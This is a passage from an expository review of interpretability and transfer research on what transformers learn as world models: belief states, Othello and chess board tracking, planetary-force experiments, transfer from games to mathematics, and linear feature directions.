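In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied what small transformers learn when the input leaves the hidden state uncertain, unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board. Their data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model is in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

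One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Call the hidden states A (about to emit 0), B (about to emit 1) and C (about to emit a random digit). If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing token x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from one particular state to another. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the state and sees the digits 1, 0, 1.

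| Digits seen so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cannot have emitted the first 1. B always emits 1 and C does so half the time, so B is twice as likely to be the source. Since B leads to C, the observer now gives C a probability of 2/3. After the third digit, the observer is certain of the state and stays certain because the order of the states is fixed.

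The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start of a sequence and after "1, 0", but the beliefs about the state differ. The difference matters later because the digit after "1, 0" always determines the state, while the first digit of a sequence never does. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction.

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on less tidy processes. In one with three states, the observer's belief keeps shifting, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. A linear map from the final layer's activations to the beliefs reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations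 matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). For this process, the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers, because no single layer held the full pattern. They did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses these beliefs.

Shai and colleagues point out that in games such as Othello and chess, the belief states correspond to board states, so a closed game is a special case in which the observer is always certain of the state. A record of the hidden state can form even when the input does not determine that state exactly, but the record's contents depend on whether it does.

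Uncertainty also seems to make the record less exact. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention performs only a partial, parallel version of the ideal update. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on the three-state process for ten times as long as the original study, and the belief probe's error kept shrinking smoothly. In a single run ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and began to level off, so the network may have been settling on an approximation of the ideal beliefs.

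### A state that divides into small parts

An Othello board has 64 squares, each with three possible contents, so there are 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) whole-board combinations, although most never occur in play. No residual stream is large enough to hold a separate probability for each combination. Othello-GPT represents each square separately, so it needs only about two dimensions per square.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers split up a hidden state in this way when its parts aren't visible in the input. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into a single token. A joint belief about all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the activations shrank to about 10 effective dimensions, with a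 separate subspace for each process. The same happened in a larger network with 480-dimensional vectors, which were large enough to hold the joint belief.

Separate records lose information only if, once the tokens are known, uncertainty about one part is still tied to uncertainty about another. Suppose a story reveals that either Anna has the key and Ben the map, or the reverse. Separate records would give each person an even chance of holding each object but omit that if Anna has the key, Ben has the map. When Shai and colleagues made their processes depend on one another in this way, the networks still began with separate records, though this made them somewhat less accurate, and only gradually added dimensions.

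Once every square in a closed game is known, there are no connections between uncertain facts to record, so a square-by-square record is compact and exact. For ordinary text, the same tendency to record each fact separately may produce records that are simple to read but miss connections between uncertain facts.

### Uncertain states in language models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moves closer to ordinary text by adding a hidden variable to otherwise normal writing. While a Gemma model generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights on these documents alone.

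A linear probe on this second model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. The probe fit the ideal observer's beliefs moderately well (R² = 0.49). On the same documents, a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, instead of moving round the ring, reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the direction from its traces in the text, and only a little from learning how it changes. Still, the model picked up a variable that each token gave only weak evidence for and that competed with everything else in the writing.

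In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. The activations for different averages lay along a smooth curve. Moving them in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700 made the predicted numbers spread out too widely on the way, while moving them along the curve preserved the spread much better. In Othello-GPT, adding one fixed direction is enough to flip a disc, perhaps partly because a square has only three possible contents, whereas an average can take any value in a range.

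In both studies the researchers chose the hidden variable. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs it might have formed about ordinary text. The search found 13 groups of features that might each encode a mixture of three or four alternatives. In five of them, the mixture predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, on at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test. Editing gave weaker evidence, since most of the 13 groups did no better than the random ones. The best candidate, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, scored 0.42, against 0.36 for the best random group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and without known hidden states researchers cannot check whether the mixtures are correct beliefs.

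### A fixed number of layers and a growing list of moves

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board one move at a time for a whole game. In any transformer, the number of layers limits how many steps can happen one after another, however long the input is.

The limit does not matter for some kinds of state. If each token represents one press of a light switch, whether the light is on depends only on whether the number of presses is odd, not on their order. Whether an Othello square is occupied is even simpler to work out, which fits the finding that a probe could read it right after the first layer's attention.

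Order matters if the tokens describe swaps in a row of cards. Starting from A, B, C, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives B, C, A. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B. A transformer can still save steps by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs until one remains. This takes about log₂ n rounds for n swaps, or six rounds for 64 swaps and 17 for 100,000. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can use such shortcuts to track any system with a finite number of states, and that for some systems a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length.

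In some games, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track the board through arbitrarily long sequences of moves. William Merrill and colleagues argued that such a transformer belongs to a class of shallow parallel circuits. These circuits are assumed to be unable to track the order of five cards through any number of shuffles, and if so, the transformer can't either. Merrill and colleagues showed that chess poses the same difficulty when the notation gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches.

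The argument concerns sequences of unlimited length, so it does not rule out exact tracking over the 60 moves of an Othello game. Six rounds of pairwise merging are enough to combine 60 moves, and eight layers leave room for them. But merging is harder in Othello than with five cards, which have only 120 possible arrangements. To combine two Othello moves without knowing the board, a network would have to represent their effect on every board where they might be played. This may be one reason Othello-GPT uses so many local rules instead.

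A large model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from results already in the text. For the cards, it could write down the whole row after every swap, so that it only has to apply one swap at a time. The number of successive steps then grows with the amount it writes. However, the output is longer, and one wrong row can make all the later ones wrong. The record is also partly in the text, so a probe of the activations at the last token may not show how the model is keeping track.

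### Exact tracking in familiar and unfamiliar games

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human chess games from Lichess to output the full position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, covering the 64 squares, the player to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters, and an output counts as correct only if all 75 are right. Because the networks were given the correct positions in training, the benchmark measures whether a network design can compute the position, not whether a representation of it forms when the network isn't trained to output it.

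One comparison tested a transformer against three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, which update a hidden state at each move. The tests used new human games, games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths as the human games, and random games played to the end. The table shows the percentage of positions that each network got exactly right.

| Network | Human games, about 8 million weights | Random games of the same lengths, about 8 million weights | Human games, about 40 million weights | Random games of the same lengths, about 40 million weights | Full-length random games, about 40 million weights |
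|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.44 | 39.10 | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 96.57 | 74.65 | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.13 | 81.62 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.12 | 88.43 | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The smaller transformer had two layers, and its results were poor, as expected if it ran out of successive steps. The larger one had six layers and almost caught up, but it also had wider vectors, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from depth. At these lengths, a fairly small transformer could still track human games almost perfectly despite the theoretical limit.

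The larger transformer tracked 99.61% of human games without a mistake, but only 76.62% of random games of the same lengths. Unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the drop, because every move in the random games had also occurred in training. The network had not simply memorised human games either, since it was 99.95% accurate on human move sequences that were not in the training data. It had learned to update positions of the kind people reach, but this ability carried over only partly to other legal positions. The championship Othello network had a similar weakness.

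The full-length random games averaged 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while the training games averaged about 67. The larger transformer was 99.99% accurate over the first 20 moves, 89.75% between moves 80 and 100, and 0.04% between moves 400 and 420. The lack of long games in training is at least part of the cause, because all three recurrent designs had also fallen to zero by move 500. The limit on depth may also contribute. The strict scoring makes the decline look worse than it is, since the transformer still had 93% of the individual labels right between moves 500 and 520, or all but about five of the 75.

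General-purpose language models train on far more varied material than chess games, but people wrote most of it and describe some situations much more often than others. For any particular kind of changing situation, the models' training data probably resembles the human games more than the random ones.

### Conditions to check in a large model

None of these experiments shows that a single property is indispensable. They do suggest when to expect a large model to have a record of a situation like Othello-GPT's record of the board:

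1. In training, predictions often depend on the hidden state, either at once or later in the same sequence, and no much simpler cue predicts almost as well.
2. The input determines the state. If it does not, researchers should look for a probability distribution over possible states and compare it with the beliefs of an ideal observer.
3. The state divides into parts with a few possible values each, and uncertainty about one part is not tied to uncertainty about another.
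4. The updates that must happen in order fit into the model's layers, or the model can write down intermediate results.
5. Training includes the kind of sequence used in the test, including unusual situations and long inputs.
6. The test calls for the state in a way that training also did. A model may fail to apply what it knows to a new kind of question, even if it has the information.

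## Does what a network learns from a game carry over to other games and tasks?

A network can represent a board accurately and still fail to use that representation to answer a question that never came up in training. Psychologists studied this problem in people as near and far transfer. For networks, the nearest test is another game on the same board, then new questions about the original game, then tasks unrelated to games.

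### One network, two sets of rules

*MetaOthello* trained eight-layer networks of Othello-GPT's design on ordinary Othello and three variants. NoMidFlip changes only the flipping rule. If a move traps a row of three discs, ordinary Othello flips all three, while NoMidFlip flips only the two at the ends. DelFlank differs much more from Othello. Its starting discs are spread out, a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board. Iago keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the squares, so the token for C4 in one game might mean G7 in the other.

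Some networks learned a single game from 20 million random sequences, and others learned two games from a mix of 20 million sequences of each. All of them predicted legal moves almost perfectly.

The researchers then trained two linear probes on the same mixed network, one on its activations during Othello games and one on those during the variant. They used the Othello probe's directions to flip or erase discs while the network was processing the variant. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as well as edits made with the variant's own directions. For NoMidFlip, the two sets of directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity of about 0.95). For DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67, but the Othello directions still worked.

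Sharing one board causes a difficulty where the rules conflict. Many lists of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and nothing in the list tells the network which game it is in. The best prediction is then a mixture. If n₁ moves are legal in Othello and n₂ in NoMidFlip, a move that is legal in both should get the probability

P(Othello) / n₁ + P(NoMidFlip) / n₂

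and a move that is legal in only one game should get only that game's term. Suppose both games are equally likely, with eight legal moves in Othello and ten in NoMidFlip. A move legal in both should get 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or about 11%, and a move legal only in Othello about 6%.

A small circuit in the middle of the network handles the conflict. The multilayer perceptron in layer 4 adds a signal for the squares whose contents differ between the two games, and almost none for the others. A single attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and the perceptron in that layer processes it further. On lists that fit both games, 48% of the probability assigned to moves legal in only one game went to Othello moves. Pushing the circuit's activations towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. The same kind of push on the next most important head in layer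 5 had no effect.

Ordinary accuracy tests would hardly reveal this circuit. When the researchers removed it, the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The network treated DelFlank differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves, so a longer list of moves that fits both games almost certainly comes from Othello. On such lists, a probe read the Othello board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. The network had identified the game as Othello in its early layers, and its representation of the DelFlank board degraded. It apparently keeps two interpretations only when its training data often fit both.

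These results come from equal mixtures of two games in one small design. They do not show that learning one game helps a network learn another, because the mixed networks were trained on both games from the start. These networks scored slightly lower than networks trained on one game, but all the scores were so close to perfect that any benefit would have been hard to detect.

### The same game under other names

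For Iago, the two sets of probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.03, no more than unrelated directions would have. The researchers then looked for a rotation that would bring them into line. Let A hold the 192 directions for Othello (three for each square) and B the corresponding ones for Iago. The best rotation R is the one that makes

‖A·R − B‖

as small as possible while preserving all lengths and angles. After rotation, the similarity was 0.98. Rotating randomly shuffled directions gave 0.68, a high baseline because a rotation in 512 dimensions is very flexible and has only 192 directions to fit.

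In a further test that did not depend on that baseline, the researchers estimated a single rotation from the network's activations on matched pairs of games. They then gave the network new Othello games and applied the rotation to its activations at one layer. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when they did this at any layer except the last. Without the rotation, its predictions for Iago were much worse than uniform guessing.

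The two boards therefore have the same internal geometry. It is less clear whether the same neurons maintain both, because a network with two separate copies of the mechanism, laid out along different directions, could produce the same test results.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, had already trained networks on Othello in several artificial "languages", each with its own token for every square. They trained a two-layer probe on games in one language and tested it, unchanged, on games in another. When two languages had no tokens in common, the probe classified 53% of squares correctly, about the same as always answering "empty". One shared token raised this to 82%, and two raised it to 97%, matching a probe's accuracy on the language it was trained on. More complicated languages, in which a move could take several tokens, needed four shared tokens to reach the same level. Probes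 also transferred between two languages with no tokens in common if each shared four tokens with a third.

This result could still be consistent with *MetaOthello*, where similar board representations formed under scrambled names. A probe carried over unchanged would fail on a rotated copy of the same representation, and Hua and colleagues did not look for a rotation. The simplest reading of both studies is that a network forms the same kind of board representation for each naming scheme, and that a few shared tokens are enough to align the two representations.

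Hua and colleagues also tested whether a skill learned in one language improved performance in the other. They trained networks in two languages on games that all began with the same three moves, which left the networks rather weak at Othello in general. They then continued training on a wider range of games in one language only. With eight shared tokens, the boards matched almost perfectly, yet performance in the second language fell.

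Transfer appeared only when the researchers trained networks to read games in either language but predict the next move in a single third set of names. Further training in one language then improved performance in both, and by the same amount for the simplest languages. A shared representation of the board was not enough for transfer, probably because a network with separate outputs also has to learn separately for each language how to turn the board into a prediction.

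### New questions about the same board

Another way to test transfer is to give a trained network a new task that depends on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, called an inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a learner's tendency towards some generalisations over others when the data allow many. A network that has learned to represent move lists as boards should, after a few examples of a new task, give the same answer for any two lists that lead to the same board.

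To measure this, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and continued training the network on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 different labellings, starting from the same network each time. If m(x) is the label that the retrained network predicts for list x, the two scores are

R-IB = average of [m(x) = m(x′)], over pairs of lists that lead to the same board

D-IB = 1 − average of [m(x) = m(x′)], over pairs that lead to different boards

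where the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. The first score is high if the network respects the board, and the second if it distinguishes between boards. Both are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would respect every board and distinguish none. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 perfect. The table compares networks that had learned to predict Othello moves with networks of the same design that started the new tasks from random weights.

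| Network | R-IB, random weights | R-IB, Othello-trained | D-IB, random weights | D-IB, Othello-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The other four designs update a hidden state at each move, and Othello training made all of them more likely to give the same label to lists of moves that reach the same board. Training did not improve the transformer's score on this measure and lowered its score on the other, although its most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time.

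Two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped such boards together. They therefore split the second score by whether the two different boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves but only 0.458 on pairs with the same ones. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

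This seems to conflict with the linear probe results, since the probes recover nearly every disc from Othello-GPT's activations, including discs that make no difference to the next move. The transformers were not identical, but the main reason for the discrepancy is probably that a short period of further training tends to use the most prominent information in the activations, while a probe can also find less prominent information. In a network trained to predict moves, the most prominent information may well be the set of legal moves.

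Random labels are also an odd task for a network that records each square separately. Two boards that differ in one disc would have almost the same record, so the network would tend to give them the same label and score lower on D-IB. The test lists were all reorderings of one set of ten opening moves, or the beginnings of such reorderings, so many of the boards must have been very alike. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than other boards, which could explain part of the split. This objection does not apply to R-IB, since two lists that reach the same board should give the same record.

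Othello training helped a lot on more natural questions. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more of the discs along the edges. The table shows the transformer's accuracy.

| Question | Random weights | Othello-trained |
|---|---|---|
| More discs overall | 75.4% | 95.6% |
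| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The network had never had to count discs, but what it had learned about the game made counting them much easier, which is a clear case of near transfer. Across the designs, a combination of the two inductive bias scores also correlated with success on these questions, strongly for the edges (0.96) and moderately for the overall count (0.48).

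### Planets: Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary motion, where the hidden state is physical. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

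The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

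They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and a model that has learned Newton's law may not recognize unlabeled numbers as values of a force.

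Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that the small transformer failed because of how the experiment presented the data. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. The published network learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token vectors reached an R² of 0.86. This imprecision makes it hard for the network to work out the distance between two points.

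Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the network predicted one position after another, and planets flew off or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training cured this. They also varied how many past positions the network received, with a marked effect on what linear probes could read:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
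|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but computed something very close to Newton's force when it was given only two. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict doesn't favor Newton's account when there is enough data for Kepler's.

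The second row of the argument, from short histories to Newton, is weaker than it looks. For small time steps Δt, the planet's acceleration is roughly

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

The network receives the last two of these positions and has to output the first. It can hardly predict the next position from only two others without working out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The force is close to a trivial case by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard for an emergent world model, because a simple formula gives it from the network's input and output. Liu and colleagues also simplified the simulations to a single planet, a sun of fixed mass and one time step, and did not check whether the networks would apply the force to a new task.

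The reply refutes the idea that ordinary transformers cannot represent such a force, but it does not overturn the original finding that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee a representation useful for other purposes. Othello's 60 tokens also start out unrelated, but learning how 60 tokens relate to one another from millions of games is far easier than learning how 7,000 bins relate for each coordinate.

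### From games to mathematics

Othello-GPT has no tokens for a mathematics problem, so researchers can study transfer from games to such distant tasks only in models that already handle text. They usually have a language model play a game, reasoning in writing before each move, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to a win.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained five models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a very small poker game) and a simple trading game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. They then tested the models on eight sets of problems, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

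| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The last two had already learned to answer questions or reason at length, and they gained far less. The games may therefore have taught the base models mainly to work through a problem in order and finish with a usable answer, which the other two could already do.

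Their results on the games support this suspicion. Before training, the smallest model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of games of noughts and crosses, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. In a dice game that was not part of the training, it won 0.2% of the time. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6% of the dice games, and so did an instruction-tuned model without the game training. This jump suggests that the base model had not been taking part properly. Training on Kuhn Poker alone also produced most of the gain on the academic problems, raising the average to 43.4, although the game has little in common with most of them.

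But practice at answering is not the whole explanation, because playing against random opponents did not help, and models trained against a fixed opponent stopped improving once they found ways to exploit it. The training was also fragile. Unless Liu and colleagues corrected for the advantage that one side has in some games, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

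The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits of reasoning in the models' games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, an unsurprising gap since few mathematics problems call for it. The same habits occur in both places, but these counts cannot establish that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

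Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a stronger comparison in *GlyphBench*, giving copies of Qwen3.5-4B the same kind of reward-based training on different material. One copy trained on 100 games, shown as grids of text symbols, and others trained on mathematics or code. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, the game-trained copy scored 63.48%, higher than the original model and the copies trained on mathematics and code. Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and games as well as algebra and arithmetic, so part of this lead may come from near transfer. But the lead does rule out the explanation that any training with rewards would have done as well.

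### Where the learning fails to carry over

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from general ability to chess. They trained three small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A strong chess network graded each move by the player's chance of winning after it, which gave the models far more information than a grade of right or wrong. The models still levelled off at 25 to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for a chess program rated 1800.

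The researchers traced this to missing knowledge of the game. They gave the models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and none of the answers was correct. Models trained without a list of legal moves in the prompt learned nothing useful. Training the models first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not improve their best performance, and it made the Llama model worse. A general ability to reason in steps helped little without a correct representation of the board. These were small models from 2024, so their failure to give any correct positions does not describe larger and later ones.

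How a game is presented can matter as much as its rules. The chess models learned from the notation people use in books and articles but did much worse with a computer notation for the same moves. In Craftax, a survival game, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the possible reward when it received the scene as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it received an image and 0.3% when it received the game's own text description. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the differences are large.

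A model that has learned a sound method of reasoning may stop using it when the task changes slightly. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used puzzles in which a model receives a short program and its output and has to find two inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 90% of new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, and worked backwards from the output step by step in 85% of cases. The researchers then used longer outputs, asked for more solutions, or chose programs whose input and output differed in length. On the harder variants, the model worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried whole answers one after another, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the programs that changed the length.

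When the training also included puzzles with exactly one solution, the model used the better method nearly twice as often on the harder variants, and its accuracy rose considerably. These extra puzzles were less like the final test than the original ones. Pang and Wang explain that when a puzzle has only one solution, each backward step is more certain, so the training rewards working backwards more consistently. More practice on puzzles similar to the test would not necessarily have had the same effect.

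### How this compares with people

Networks, like chess players, do well at near transfer, where a new task shares elements with the old one. Networks trained on Othello count discs more easily, and chess players keep much of their skill when they play Chess960. Both also depend on familiar surface patterns more than one would expect from the rules alone.

In tests of far transfer, however, chess lessons brought children no clear benefit in mathematics once researchers used active control groups, while training on games improved language models by up to ten points, and in one study by more than training on mathematics did. Much of a base model's gain may come from practice in answering questions, which schoolchildren have had for years, so these results don't show that models transfer better than children. The model that had already learned to reason at length is a closer match to a schoolchild,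 and it gained 1.4 points. Experiments on models are also easier to control than experiments on children, since researchers can train identical copies of a model on different material.

The gains in mathematics also provide little evidence about world models. Researchers measured them by counting correct answers from models that write out their reasoning. Such a model could answer more questions correctly without keeping a better internal record of any board. A network like Othello-GPT could also have an excellent internal record that never appears in its output as text.

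## Do large models code features as game networks do, and do the same tools read them?

A model's score on a new task does not show how the model stores information. If large models store information in the same form as Othello-GPT does, the probes and edits that worked on Othello-GPT should also work on them. Many researchers expect the form to be the same because they think neural networks in general store information as directions in their activations.

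### A feature as a direction

Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "D5 holds my disc" or "this text is in French". According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector x is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

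Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and aᵢ is its strength. If all the directions are at right angles, projecting x onto wᵢ gives exactly aᵢ. A language model probably needs far more features than it has dimensions, so its directions cannot all be at right angles, and the projection then includes some interference from other features:

wᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), over all other features j

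Suppose only two features are active, with strengths 3 and 2, and the dot product of their directions is 0.1. Projecting onto the first direction gives 3.2 instead of 3. The error stays small as long as few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who leads much of the company's research on how models work internally, argues that this definition mixes two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning a single number describes it, and the second is that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. Researchers could adapt most of their methods to features with several dimensions, but if features didn't add and scale this way, they would have to rethink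 even how to interpret a network's weights.

### Why the Othello result counted as a successful prediction

Othello-GPT at first looked like a counterexample, because researchers could read and edit its board with two-layer probes but not with linear ones. Nanda took this as moderate evidence that the network used a truly nonlinear code. In a separate discussion with Wattenberg, Olah had predicted on the record that the two-layer probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. The discovery of the mine-and-yours coding proved him right. This supports the hypothesis more than another successful linear probe would, because informed people disagreed beforehand about the outcome.

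This kind of evidence has a weakness, though, because almost any code can be made to look linear with enough freedom to redefine the features. Whenever a linear probe fails, a supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the researchers chose the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

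The Othello result holds up fairly well against this objection. The new labels were simple, and they made sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. In a separate test, adding the new directions to the activations changed the network's moves as expected. A claim about a large model should meet the same standard.

Nanda himself called the step to language models speculative, partly because Othello-GPT probably has capacity to spare.

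### Maps of fixed facts

Researchers have since found many directions in large models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists work from 2023 and 2024 that found directions for whether a statement is true and for numerical facts, such as the latitude and longitude of places and people's birth and death years. The best-known example is Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's 2023 paper on space and time. Other studies found directions for sentiment, toxic language, refusal of requests, and characteristics of the user.

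The results on places mean that a linear probe can read a rough map of the world from a language model. A model can store this map in its weights, whereas Othello-GPT has to compute its board from the moves of each game. Paris has the same longitude in every document, so a model can learn the figure during training and retrieve it whenever the name appears. The colour of the disc on D5 depends on the game and may change with the next move.

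Successful probes for place and time therefore support the idea that large models and game networks encode features in similar ways, but they are not evidence that large models update a record as events happen. Another objection is that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because one can treat them as two separate features.

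The researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, for groups of similar directions. In both models they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. GPT-2 also had a circular arrangement for the years of the 20th century. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k sits at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

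If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, Wednesday is about 103° from Monday, and Sunday is next to Monday. If they were placed in order along a single direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day or month.

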